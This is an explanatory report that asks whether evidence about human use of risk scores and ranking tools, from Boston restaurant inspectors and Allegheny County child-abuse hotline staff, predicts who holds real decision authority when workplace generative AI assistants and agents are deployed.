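# Do findings from risk scores and recommendation tools predict who decides when generative AI agents are used at work?

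## Decision rights, prediction tools, assistants and agents

Employers have long given their staff statistical predictions. A restaurant inspector gets a ranking of kitchens by risk, a hotline worker a score for the danger to a child, and a hiring manager an applicant's test result. A person still makes the decision, and researchers can count how often that person follows the prediction. From 2023 onwards, employers also deployed generative AI, both language models that write replies to customers or patients and systems that go on to issue refunds or change program code. It is an open question whether the older findings predict who decides under the newer systems. Answering it requires some terms from the economics of organisations.

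### Formal and real authority

A decision right is the recognised power in an organisation to settle a given question, such as whom to hire or which reply to send. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Inside a firm, the holder usually doesn't own this right, because they cannot sell it. A machine operator, for example, may run and maintain the machine but may not sell it and keep the money. Firms therefore have to assign decision rights through internal rules, then measure and reward performance so that people use them well.

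Jensen and Meckling focused mainly on knowledge that is hard to pass on. Decisions improve when the person with the right to decide also has the relevant knowledge, and a firm can bring the two together by moving either one. In these terms, a risk score moves knowledge by giving a summary of many past cases to someone who keeps the right to decide. Software that pays out refunds unprompted looks more like moving the right itself.

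A person can hold a decision right and still have little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and "the effective control over decisions" real authority. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

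Their explanation is based on what each person knows. A subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. (Economists call this person an "agent", a usage unrelated to software agents.) His superior can look into the projects too, but that takes up her time. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, whatever he recommended. If she does not, her best course is to accept his recommendation, since a project she picked without knowing enough might well be worse. The argument holds only if the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to hers, so that his favourite project is still worth having.

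If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. When the superior is informed in 30% of cases and the subordinate in 90%, that share is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, even though the superior formally decides everything. Overload and urgency both lower *E*, so a superior with too many decisions, or too little time for each, endorses proposals she would have rejected on a closer look.

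Much of the theory concerns how to motivate a subordinate who has a career and private interests, which belongs to the economic models of who should decide. The rubber-stamping argument doesn't depend on motivation, so it may still apply when the subordinate is software. It requires someone with formal authority who knows less about the case than went into the proposal and has reason to think the proposal is tolerable. A support worker reviewing the eightieth machine-written draft of the day seems to meet these conditions.

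Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the same distinction to research with AI systems. Whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. They argue that human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial". The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not measure how often approval is ceremonial.

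### The four steps of a decision

Authority can also sit in different hands at different moments of the same decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. In plainer words, somebody proposes an option, somebody approves it, somebody carries it out and somebody checks the result. (Their "monitoring" is a little wider than checking, since it includes measuring and rewarding the people who decide.)

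Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out decisions "decision management", and approving and checking them "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations separate the two when the people who make decisions do not bear the financial consequences. The owner of a small shop can do all four tasks herself because she has the knowledge and pays for her own mistakes. A manager in a large corporation spends other people's money, so others approve and check what he does.

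Software bears no financial consequences, so Fama and Jensen's argument, taken at face value, clearly supports leaving approval and checking to someone else. But they were concerned with self-interested managers, and a language model may issue a wrong refund for reasons unrelated to self-interest. The case for having someone else approve and check its decisions therefore rests more on the cost of errors than on self-interest.

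### One refund request, three tools

This report covers three kinds of software. A narrow prediction tool gives one kind of output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, for one defined decision. An assistant is a language-model system that answers or drafts on request, and a person decides how to use its output. An agent is a language-model system that takes actions through software tools over several steps.

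Suppose a customer writes that her 80-dollar headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop lets a support worker refund up to 100 dollars, and a team leader reviews a sample of refunds every Friday. Without a tool, the worker proposes, approves and carries out the refund, and the team leader does the checking.

Now the shop buys a fraud score. The worker sees a score of 12 out of 100 next to the claim and takes it into account, but still has to decide whether to propose paying, refusing, or asking for a photograph. If the shop attaches a recommendation to the score, such as "pay below 30", the software does most of the proposing. The worker approves and pays as before.

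A drafting assistant does more of the proposing. Its draft includes an apology, a promise to refund the full 80 dollars and a line saying the customer can keep the broken headphones. Letting the customer keep them is also a decision, though the worker may not notice that. She approves the draft by pressing send, then makes the payment herself.

An agent looks up the order, finds the delivery record, applies the refund policy, issues the payment and writes to the customer. It has taken over both proposing the refund and carrying it out. Who approves the refund depends on how the shop sets up the agent. The shop can require an approval prompt, a request by the agent for permission to take one specific action, so that the worker allows or refuses the payment. It can waive the prompt for sums below 100 dollars, in which case a manager has approved those refunds in advance as a class and nobody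 approves them individually. Or it can install an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

| Step | Fraud score | Drafting assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Worker, with the score as information or as a recommendation | Mostly software | Software |
| Approving | Worker | Worker, by sending the draft | Worker at a prompt, a standing rule, or an automatic reviewer |
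| Carrying out | Worker | Worker, using the software's wording | Software |
| Checking | Team leader | Team leader | Team leader, from a log, or another model |

Aghion and Tirole call the set-up without prompts "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts without prior approval, and the superior can stop or reverse the action later, at a cost. She therefore steps in only when letting the action stand would cost more than reversing it. Recovering a mistaken 80-dollar refund from an angry customer would probably cost the shop more than 80 dollars, so the refund stands even when the team leader spots it on Friday. The agent then has real authority over small refunds, although the team leader keeps the same formal right to reverse them.

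Who decides depends on how the employer connects a tool to its other systems, as well as on the kind of tool. A shop could connect its fraud score to the payment system so that every claim scoring above 90 is refused automatically. The prediction tool would then perform both the approving and carrying-out steps. Any comparison of scores with agents has to take these connections into account.

### What the usual measures capture

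Written rules, such as job descriptions, the 100-dollar limit and an agent's permission settings, show who has formal authority to decide. Evidence of real authority comes from counts of behaviour, and each count is evidence about a different step.

The best-known measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations from which the person departs. It applies to the approving step, and the same rate can reflect very different levels of scrutiny. In the Aghion–Tirole account, a superior overrules a proposal only if she has informed herself and disagrees, so the override rate is the chance that she informs herself multiplied by the chance that she then disagrees. A worker who examines every case and disagrees with a tenth of the recommendations has an override rate of 10%, and she has real authority. A worker who examines one case in five and disagrees with half of the recommendations she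 examines also has a rate of 10%, but four out of five recommendations go through unexamined. To tell these workers apart, a study also needs data such as the time spent on each case, or whether overrides fall on the cases where the tool was wrong.

Counting overrides also treats every departure from a recommendation as a complete rejection. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) instead represents delegated authority as a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the organisation follows its own reference recommendation and 1 means that it follows the AI's. For example, if a worker would have paid nothing on her own, the software proposes 80 dollars, and she pays 40, the weight is one half. Dixon tested the idea in simulations and on replayed market data, not in a workplace, but the same calculation can be applied to any decision about an amount.

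For assistants, researchers can measure real authority over the proposal by counting the share of drafts that people use. The result depends heavily on what counts as use, since a worker who rewrites half a draft uses it less fully than one who sends it unchanged. Counts of sent text also miss any ideas a worker takes from a draft she discards.

Two more measures apply to agents. The approval rate is the share of approval prompts that a person grants. It covers only actions that trigger a prompt, so if a shop waives prompts for refunds below 100 dollars, its approval rate gives no information about those refunds. The second measure is the number of interruptions, where a person stops an agent in the middle of its work. It bears on real authority over the carrying-out step. A low count, like a low override rate, is ambiguous because the worker may have watched closely and been content, or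 may not have been watching.

The rates also have different denominators. Override rates are calculated per recommendation and approval rates per prompt, while interruption rates may be calculated per run of thirty actions. Comparing a 10% override rate with a 10% interruption rate therefore shows very little about whether people have gained or lost control.

A productivity gain measures neither kind of authority. If the time per refund request falls from six minutes to four, the worker may be typing less and reading as carefully as before, or she may have stopped reading. Higher customer satisfaction doesn't show who decides either, since it can rise whether the worker or the AI holds real authority.

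### When a finding carries over

A finding about narrow prediction tools carries over if it also holds for assistants or agents. Statisticians study a formal version of this problem, called transportability, to determine when they can use the effect found in one population to predict the effect in another.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, begin with a trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researcher can keep the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's age distribution. In general terms, the effect in the new setting is the sum, over types of case, of the effect in each type times that type's share in the new setting:

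$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^{*}(z)$$

Here *y* is the outcome (an override), *do(x)* means that somebody deliberately puts the treatment (the tool) in place, *z* is the type of case (routine or hard), and the star marks the new setting.

Suppose workers in one office override 10% of recommendations on routine cases and 40% on hard ones, and 80% of the office's cases are routine and 20% hard. Its overall override rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. In a second office with an even split of cases, the same behavior would produce a rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. If the second office's rate were also 16%, its workers would be overriding less often on at least one type of case, so the matching overall rates would not mean that the first office's result had replicated.

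All of this assumes that the rates within each type stay the same, and Pearl and Bareinboim show how that assumption can fail. Suppose people are grouped by language skill instead of age, and skill is correlated with age but only age affects the response. New Yorkers at a given skill level may be much older than Angelenos at the same level, and so respond differently. The same problem would arise in the office if "hard" meant "over 100 dollars" but workers overrode because of missing paperwork. If expensive claims in the second office arrive with complete paperwork, the 40% will not hold there. A researcher cannot always tell from the observed data which causal explanation is true, and so needs some idea of *why* people override as well as how often.

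The tool can also change the mix of cases. If an agent settles all the routine refunds, only hard cases reach the worker, and the predicted override rate among the cases she sees rises to 40% even though she is no more sceptical than before. When the treatment affects *z*, Pearl and Bareinboim's rule uses the shares after the treatment is in place, so using shares from before the agent arrived would give the wrong prediction.

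A harder problem arises when the new setting includes a type of case that was absent from the old one. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) built an example from a trial of text messages offering either home-testing kits for sexually transmitted infections or testing at a walk-in clinic. They kept only the data on 1,016 men and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered clinic testing. The prediction formula also requires a value for women, which the data on men could not supply.

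Zivich and colleagues consider three responses. The analyst can answer for men only, which leaves the clinic without guidance for more than half of its patients. She can drop gender from the analysis and let men stand in for women. Or she can fill the gap with a range of plausible values from outside knowledge and carry the uncertainty through to the result. They favour the third option and point out that the simpler ones are less cautious than they appear, because using the men's result for everyone assumes that the adjustment for women is exactly zero. Their method did well when compared with the full trial, which had included women, but the test favoured it because the "accurate" outside information also came from that trial.

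The same exercise works for the office. Suppose a third office has 40% routine cases, 40% hard cases and 20% of a kind that no earlier study covered, such as requests where an agent proposes to close a customer's account. With override rates of 10% for routine cases and 40% for hard ones, the known types contribute 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 20% to the overall rate. The unknown type's override rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 20% and 40%. Outside evidence that the missing rate is between 10% and 40% would narrow the prediction to between 22% and 28%. Without such evidence, the old study supports only the wider range. Agents do bring new types of action, so this limit applies to them.

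Even a perfect match of case types would not be enough to apply findings about risk scores to agents. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) also requires that both settings receive the same treatment. The 10% and 40% in the example record how people respond to a number on a screen. Reweighting them cannot show how people respond to a fluent paragraph or a request for permission to pay. Applying the findings to agents therefore requires the further assumption that people respond to both tools for the same reasons. Pearl and Bareinboim state plainly that nothing transfers between two settings that share no mechanism.

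Workers may rewrite AI drafts more often on hard cases than on routine ones, even if the rates are far from 40% and 10%. If they override scores more often on hard cases because they have information about those cases that the software lacks, they have the same reason to rewrite a draft, and the difference should reappear. There is much less reason to expect it if they override scores because a bare number is easy to dismiss.

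## Restaurant inspectors and risk rankings

For eight weeks in early 2016, Boston's restaurant inspectors worked from lists that mixed their own choices with the top picks of two algorithms. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated the pilot in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. Both algorithms predicted health violations better than the inspectors did, but the inspectors often passed over the restaurants the algorithms added. The figures below come from a preliminary working paper of the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, so the published figures may differ slightly.

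### Three ways to choose a restaurant

The department had 20 to 30 inspectors, each covering at least one of 22 neighbourhoods. They were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but had time to reach only about 40% of them, so the order of visits mattered. They usually chose where to go next as the day went on. The head inspector wanted them to put the greatest risks to public health first and, where possible, keep the trips between visits short.

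The pilot compared three ways of prioritizing restaurants. In the first, inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The second used the average of the violations found at each restaurant in past inspections. The third used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were past violations and data from the review site Yelp, including star ratings, prices and the text of reviews.

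The random forest came from a public contest that more than 700 people signed up for. In *Crowdsourcing City Government* (2016), Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues estimated that the winning entry would have found 50% more violations than the city's usual inspections, and the runner-up 32% more. They counted a minor violation as one point, a critical one as two and a direct risk of food-borne illness as five, and the pilot used the same weights. The city chose the runner-up because its own staff could run it more easily, according to an earlier draft of the study, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019).

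The pilot ran in four periods of about two weeks, from 1 February to 25 March. For each period, the city's data team took the top restaurants from all three rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list per inspector. The department asked inspectors to work down their lists in order. It told them the data team had added restaurants with a higher chance of violations, but did not mention algorithms.

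In terms of the four steps, the software and the inspectors both proposed visits, but the inspectors still chose where to go and carried out the visits. They therefore had real authority over where they went, though it is less clear whether they had a formal right to skip a restaurant. The 2019 draft describes skipping as a failure to comply with "inspection directives", while the later versions describe it as a use of the inspectors' decision authority.

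### How often inspectors followed the lists

The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, and inspectors visited 361 of them. To compare the methods fairly, Glaeser and colleagues focused on the 674 restaurants that were in at least one method's top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of these.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Weighted violations per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
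| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or more methods | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Visits to restaurants that only the random forest had ranked turned up 5.03 more weighted violations than visits to the inspectors' own picks. The gain was 4.88 for the simple average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using past records at all. However, the true difference between the two algorithms could plausibly be up to about four points in either direction.

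No inspector had time to finish the list, so an unvisited restaurant was not necessarily one the inspector rejected. But if inspectors had simply worked down the shuffled lists, they would have visited about 42% of the restaurants in each row of the table. Instead, they visited well over half of their own picks and under a third of the algorithms' picks. Nearly every inspector showed this preference. Restaurants picked by two or more methods had the most violations, but inspectors did not visit 70% of them.

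The published abstract states that the prediction gains "did not result in improved decisions", but the article's summary for managers states that they did "not fully" do so. The second version fits the figures better. Based on the table, inspectors found an average of about 9.2 weighted violations per visit over 280 visits. Their own rankings averaged about 8 (8.19 in the 2019 draft), and they would have found about 10.3 if they had visited every row at the same rate. By this rough estimate, the lists helped a little, and the inspectors gave up about half of the available gain. The pilot did not test this directly because it had no comparison group of inspectors working without the lists.

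The arithmetic also assumes that the skipped restaurants were as dirty as the visited ones in the same row. If inspectors skipped places they knew to be clean, the algorithms look better than they were and the overrides were good judgement. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had visited only the highest-ranked restaurants on the algorithms' lists, but that check can't show whether inspectors chose restaurants using knowledge the ranking left out. Glaeser and colleagues accept that the gains might be smaller if inspectors followed the lists more closely.

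### Were the overrides justified?

City staff later asked inspectors why they had departed from the lists, and the most common answer was distance. The lists did not account for travel, and inspectors said they tried to visit nearby restaurants that they thought were likely to have violations. This is a legitimate reason, since the department wanted short trips. But Glaeser and colleagues compared each trip with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking, and found that inspectors had often passed up a closer option.

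The other possible justifications did little better:

- **Overdue visits.** The inspectors' picks had gone 181 days without an inspection on average, compared with 165 for the simple average and 153 for the random forest. The differences were too uncertain to count as evidence that inspectors were catching up on overdue visits.
- **Serious violations.** The algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity, so inspectors were not trading quantity for seriousness.
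- **Popular restaurants.** Inspectors might have favoured places where more people eat, but the number of Yelp reviews hardly differed between the restaurants they visited and those they skipped.

Habit is a more plausible explanation. People involved in the pilot recalled that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants and older or cheaper businesses. The restaurants inspectors picked had been open for a mean of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 years for the random forest's picks and 3.2 for the simple average's. The 2019 draft, which grouped the restaurants differently, gives 28.6, 18.9 and 20.5 years. The inspectors' picks were older in both versions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. These rules of thumb may have served inspectors well when they had no other information, and inspectors may have kept using them after better information arrived.

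Glaeser and colleagues doubt that dislike of algorithms was the cause, because the department hadn't told inspectors that algorithms were involved and the inspectors had reportedly welcomed the use of data. They also doubt that inspectors were protecting friends, since the department moved inspectors to a new neighbourhood every two years.

Concern about fairness is harder to rule out as a reason the inspectors departed from the rankings. In the 2019 draft, about 54% of the restaurants on each algorithm's list served ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors' picks. Some inspection departments are wary of this kind of targeting. Glaeser and colleagues did not test whether this concern influenced the inspectors, and they cautioned in the draft that the inspectors might not be making bad decisions. In the published abstract, they also accept that inspectors departed from the rankings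 "partly to consider other organizational objectives", although outcomes were no better.

The pilot therefore gives fairly good evidence that the inspectors' stated reasons did not justify most of the overrides, and weaker evidence that the overrides were mistakes. Studies elsewhere show that whether an override is a mistake depends on what officials know. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a Senegalese experiment by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion, and officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out, which was sensible if they were passing over unpromising cases.

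But *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another experiment in Senegal, found that property valuations for tax were more accurate when they were based entirely on rules than when officials had some discretion. The main reason was that the officials knew too little about the properties. This is close to Jensen and Meckling's point that the right to decide should go with the relevant knowledge. An employer needs to know who has that knowledge before it can tell whether a high override rate is a problem.

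### Interviews with other departments

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments to find out whether Boston was unusual. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, and all of them left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

The working paper describes 29 of these interviews, covering 37 cities, in more detail. Seven departments used some kind of data-driven algorithm. Those that had tried more sophisticated versions, such as models using Google or Twitter data, had all gone back to something simpler. More than 70% of the 29 rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

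Managers defended discretion mainly by arguing that inspectors know things that are missing from the data. One gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and fall behind on hygiene when the season starts. Others mentioned the need to group visits by area. Two departments valued discretion because flexibility reduces burnout among inspectors.

In one department with algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used them, and only four used them every week. Someone who never opens a recommendation isn't overriding it in the usual sense, because she hasn't considered it. A study that counted only opened recommendations would miss this non-use.

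Boston kept experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years, then returned to its old system. That system used no data to set priorities, apart from required visits and complaints about specific incidents.

### The expectation for later tools

If assistants and agents follow the same pattern as this case, employers will leave the formal right to decide with the people who already have it, and those people will often override the software. A more accurate model will then improve decisions less than one would expect from its accuracy, unless something else about the work changes.

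In a randomised trial in child protection, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) found that giving workers an algorithm's predictions reduced child injury admissions by 21%, even though the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically. This is evidence against the stronger claim that people who use their discretion always waste the gains.

The Boston evidence is also narrow. It comes from one department over eight weeks, and not every city with a similar tool leaves the decision to inspectors. In Chicago, the Director of Food Protection considers the risk scores and then writes the inspectors' schedules.

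Chicago also shows why "violations found" is an imperfect measure of a good decision. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that a restaurant's score depended most on which group of inspectors had last visited it. One group had found critical violations in 41% of its inspections and another in 2%. It was impossible to tell from the data whether the first group was stricter or had been visiting worse restaurants. Glaeser and colleagues raise the same concern about rankings based on past violations in Boston.

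The tool only told inspectors which restaurant to visit, and newer tools may do the same. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) proposes using a language model to read customer reviews and move suspicious restaurants up the inspection queue. On past data, the system flagged seven of eight restaurants that later closed because of vermin. No inspectors took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether they would follow the new queue.

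Overriding was also unusually easy in Boston. An inspector who ignored a recommendation could drive to the restaurant she already had in mind, and the head inspector had asked her to write down her preferences before she saw the list. A support worker who rejects a drafted reply has to write another one, often without having first formed a view of her own. If the Boston inspectors overrode so often because it took no extra work, people using drafting tools will probably override less often, even if they are no more convinced that the software is right.

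## Child-abuse hotline workers and risk scores

The Boston inspectors could freely ignore a ranking, but child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a supervisor's agreement to skip an investigation when a report's risk score is very high. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports of suspected abuse or neglect since August 2016. For the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made some scores wrong, which let researchers test whether staff followed them.

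### What the score predicts and who sees it

When a teacher or relative calls the hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then reviews the report. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse, so the tool can affect only decisions about other allegations.

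The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, combined two statistical models. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that one model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. If one sibling scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and another scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that a high score from that model could reflect something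 other than serious abuse or neglect.

Neither model estimated whether the allegation in the call was true, and the predictions were fairly rough. Grimon and Mills cite an accuracy of 0.72 for the Allegheny tool, which means it would rank a child who later entered foster care above one who did not about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff could therefore have good reasons to disagree even with a correctly calculated score.

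According to the county's review, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Researchers can therefore use the investigator's conclusion to check the screening decision, because the score has not directly influenced that conclusion.

### The right to close a high-scoring case

Under the first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" flag on the report. Cheng and colleagues found that 29.3% of children in the reports where staff had a choice received this flag. The flag made an investigation the default, but a supervisor could close the report without one if she documented her reasons.

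How far the rule shifted the right to decide depends on who held it before. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe call screeners as deciding ordinary reports themselves and needing approval only to close a flagged one. On that account, the rule moved the right to close high-scoring cases from the screener to the supervisor, but the screener could still start an investigation. Cheng and colleagues, who observed the office in 2021, describe the supervisor as making the final decision on every report. If so, she already had the right to close these cases, and the rule made closing them more laborious and made investigation the default, whatever the screener recommended.

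On either account, the people who set the threshold gained some authority, because they decided in advance what should normally happen to a whole class of reports. A manager does something similar when she lets an AI agent pay small refunds without asking her.

Supervisors often overrode the default, though the counts vary. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of flagged children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff closed 34% of flagged cases, and the county's figures in *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) imply that they closed 39% of flagged reports. The studies cover different periods and do not all count the same unit, so the differences do not show a trend. Even the lowest figure is high enough to show that staff did not treat the default as an order.

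The county has since expanded its use of defaults. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 triggered a "high-risk protocol" if the household included a child under 16, and staff saw an alert instead of the number. A score of 1 to 12 triggered a "low-risk protocol" if every child was at least seven, and the default was to close the report. For these reports, the software now proposes a decision as well as supplying information, though the county says supervisors can override both defaults and "do so regularly".

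### What staff did with wrong scores

The fault arose because some database queries wrongly returned zeros. A family with five earlier reports could appear to have none, for example, and its score might be too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores shown on the screen with scores recalculated from the correct records. They excluded reports where staff had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports.

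Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the screen, two reports that both showed a 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county went on to open a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

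Staff also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If a report should have been flagged, staff were about as likely to investigate it when the tool showed a score far below the correct one as when it showed the flag.

Still, the workers paid some attention to the tool. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% after the county adopted it, probably because the county was already investigating as many reports as it could. But the rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports whose correct score called for a flag, and fell for low- and moderate-risk reports.

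The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those the fault had wrongly flagged, and they took this as a sign that staff could spot the mistakes. In a later version of the study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports. With so few, a share of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

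The 2022 version also includes a more informative comparison, between wrongly flagged reports and similar reports with correct scores and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged reports, although the result missed Fogliato and colleagues' strict threshold for statistical significance. Investigations of these reports were less likely to lead to services for the family. Staff may well have resisted some wrong flags and still ordered investigations that they would not otherwise have ordered.

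The rule may explain this asymmetry. A screener who thought a score was too low could recommend an investigation without any special procedure, but to close a flagged report, a supervisor had to agree and document why. Fear of missing an abused child would have the same effect, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished with these data.

Another problem with the comparison is that the fault did not affect reports at random. False zeros presumably distorted scores most for families with long records, who may also be at higher risk for other reasons. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated reports with understated scores even more often than correctly scored reports with the same true score. If staff had only corrected for the fault, the rates would have been equal, so these reports probably contained other signs of danger. Most of the errors were also small, with only 10%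 of cases off by more than five points.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but it does not show that they recognised particular scores as wrong. A screener who gave most weight to the call and the family's history would have made the same decisions without suspecting a fault. The wrong scores continued until December 2017, so good decisions on individual reports evidently did not reveal the fault quickly.

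### How staff reason about the score

Researchers visited the office in July 2021 to find out what staff were thinking. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report on about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff relied on the score less when they had information about the family that the model lacked, or when they thought it predicted the wrong thing. A screener has to consider whether a child is safe now, which is a different question from whether the child will be in foster care in two years.

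According to the county's review, screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they worked out a causal story about the family from details of the allegation, then used it to decide whether to rely on the score or overrule it. They did not know which data went into the score or how the tool weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different inputs to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, so agreement with the tool did not always mean that staff found it convincing.

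It is unclear whether the screeners formed their own view before seeing the score. Cheng and colleagues say the screeners made a recommendation and then ran the tool, while Kawakami and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, describe the score as one input to the recommendation. The order matters because a person who has already written down her view can treat the score as a second opinion.

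Cheng and colleagues also compared staff decisions with a rule based on the tool alone, under which every report scoring 15 or more would be investigated. That rule would have led to investigations for 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff decisions led to investigations for 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. Staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records that raised the score. One worker, quoted in a summary of the study published by the research lab GroupLens (2022), dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as having "nothing to do with what's going on today".

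The gap had been 11.3 points before staff began using the tool. The comparison therefore mainly shows that staff kept real authority and continued to decide in much the same way, whether or not their decisions were fair. Cheng and colleagues also used the corrected scores throughout, so some of the disagreements they counted were between staff decisions and scores that staff had never seen.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasoning in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they were unlikely to change their minds, and they said the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. They did not object to algorithms in principle.

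The Allegheny staff gave much the same reasons, and they may be correct. But a caseworker can say that context is missing whether the algorithm is right or wrong, so this explanation cannot show that an override was justified. The wrong-score study is more persuasive because it also followed what happened after the investigation.

### Later evaluations

It is harder to tell whether the tool improved decisions overall. According to the county's review, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that a larger share of investigations led the county to open a case after the tool arrived, which suggests better targeting. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped develop the tool. However, an evaluation of the second version, the county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), found that staff investigated far more of the children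 under the high-risk protocol, but the chance that an investigation led to services fell by 8 percentage points. That chance also fell for the more serious reports that the law requires the county to investigate, so other policy changes may explain at least part of the decline.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period and included all the reports where staff had a choice, had found no clear change. The results may differ because the rule restricts discretion most for the highest-risk reports, but neither result tests this.

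The county's review also cites a randomised trial in Colorado in which a similar tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%. The trial also found that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from elsewhere, which is more relevant to the question of who decides.

### When experienced staff can catch errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores in large part because they had access to other information. Screeners had heard the call and could open the records, which the fault had not affected, so they could see a family's real history even when the tool had counted it as zero.

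Staff also had only one number to judge, with no explanation. Showing them the tool's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it might also have persuaded them that they no longer needed to look at the original records. A fluent summary of the family's history would carry the same risk.

Finally, staff had time to inspect the evidence and knew how to read it, because they had made these decisions before the tool existed. Their time was limited. The two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes, but they started each one from a report that a screener had already prepared. Workers who join after a tool arrives may never learn to decide without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions, so their account of what mattered is informed conjecture.

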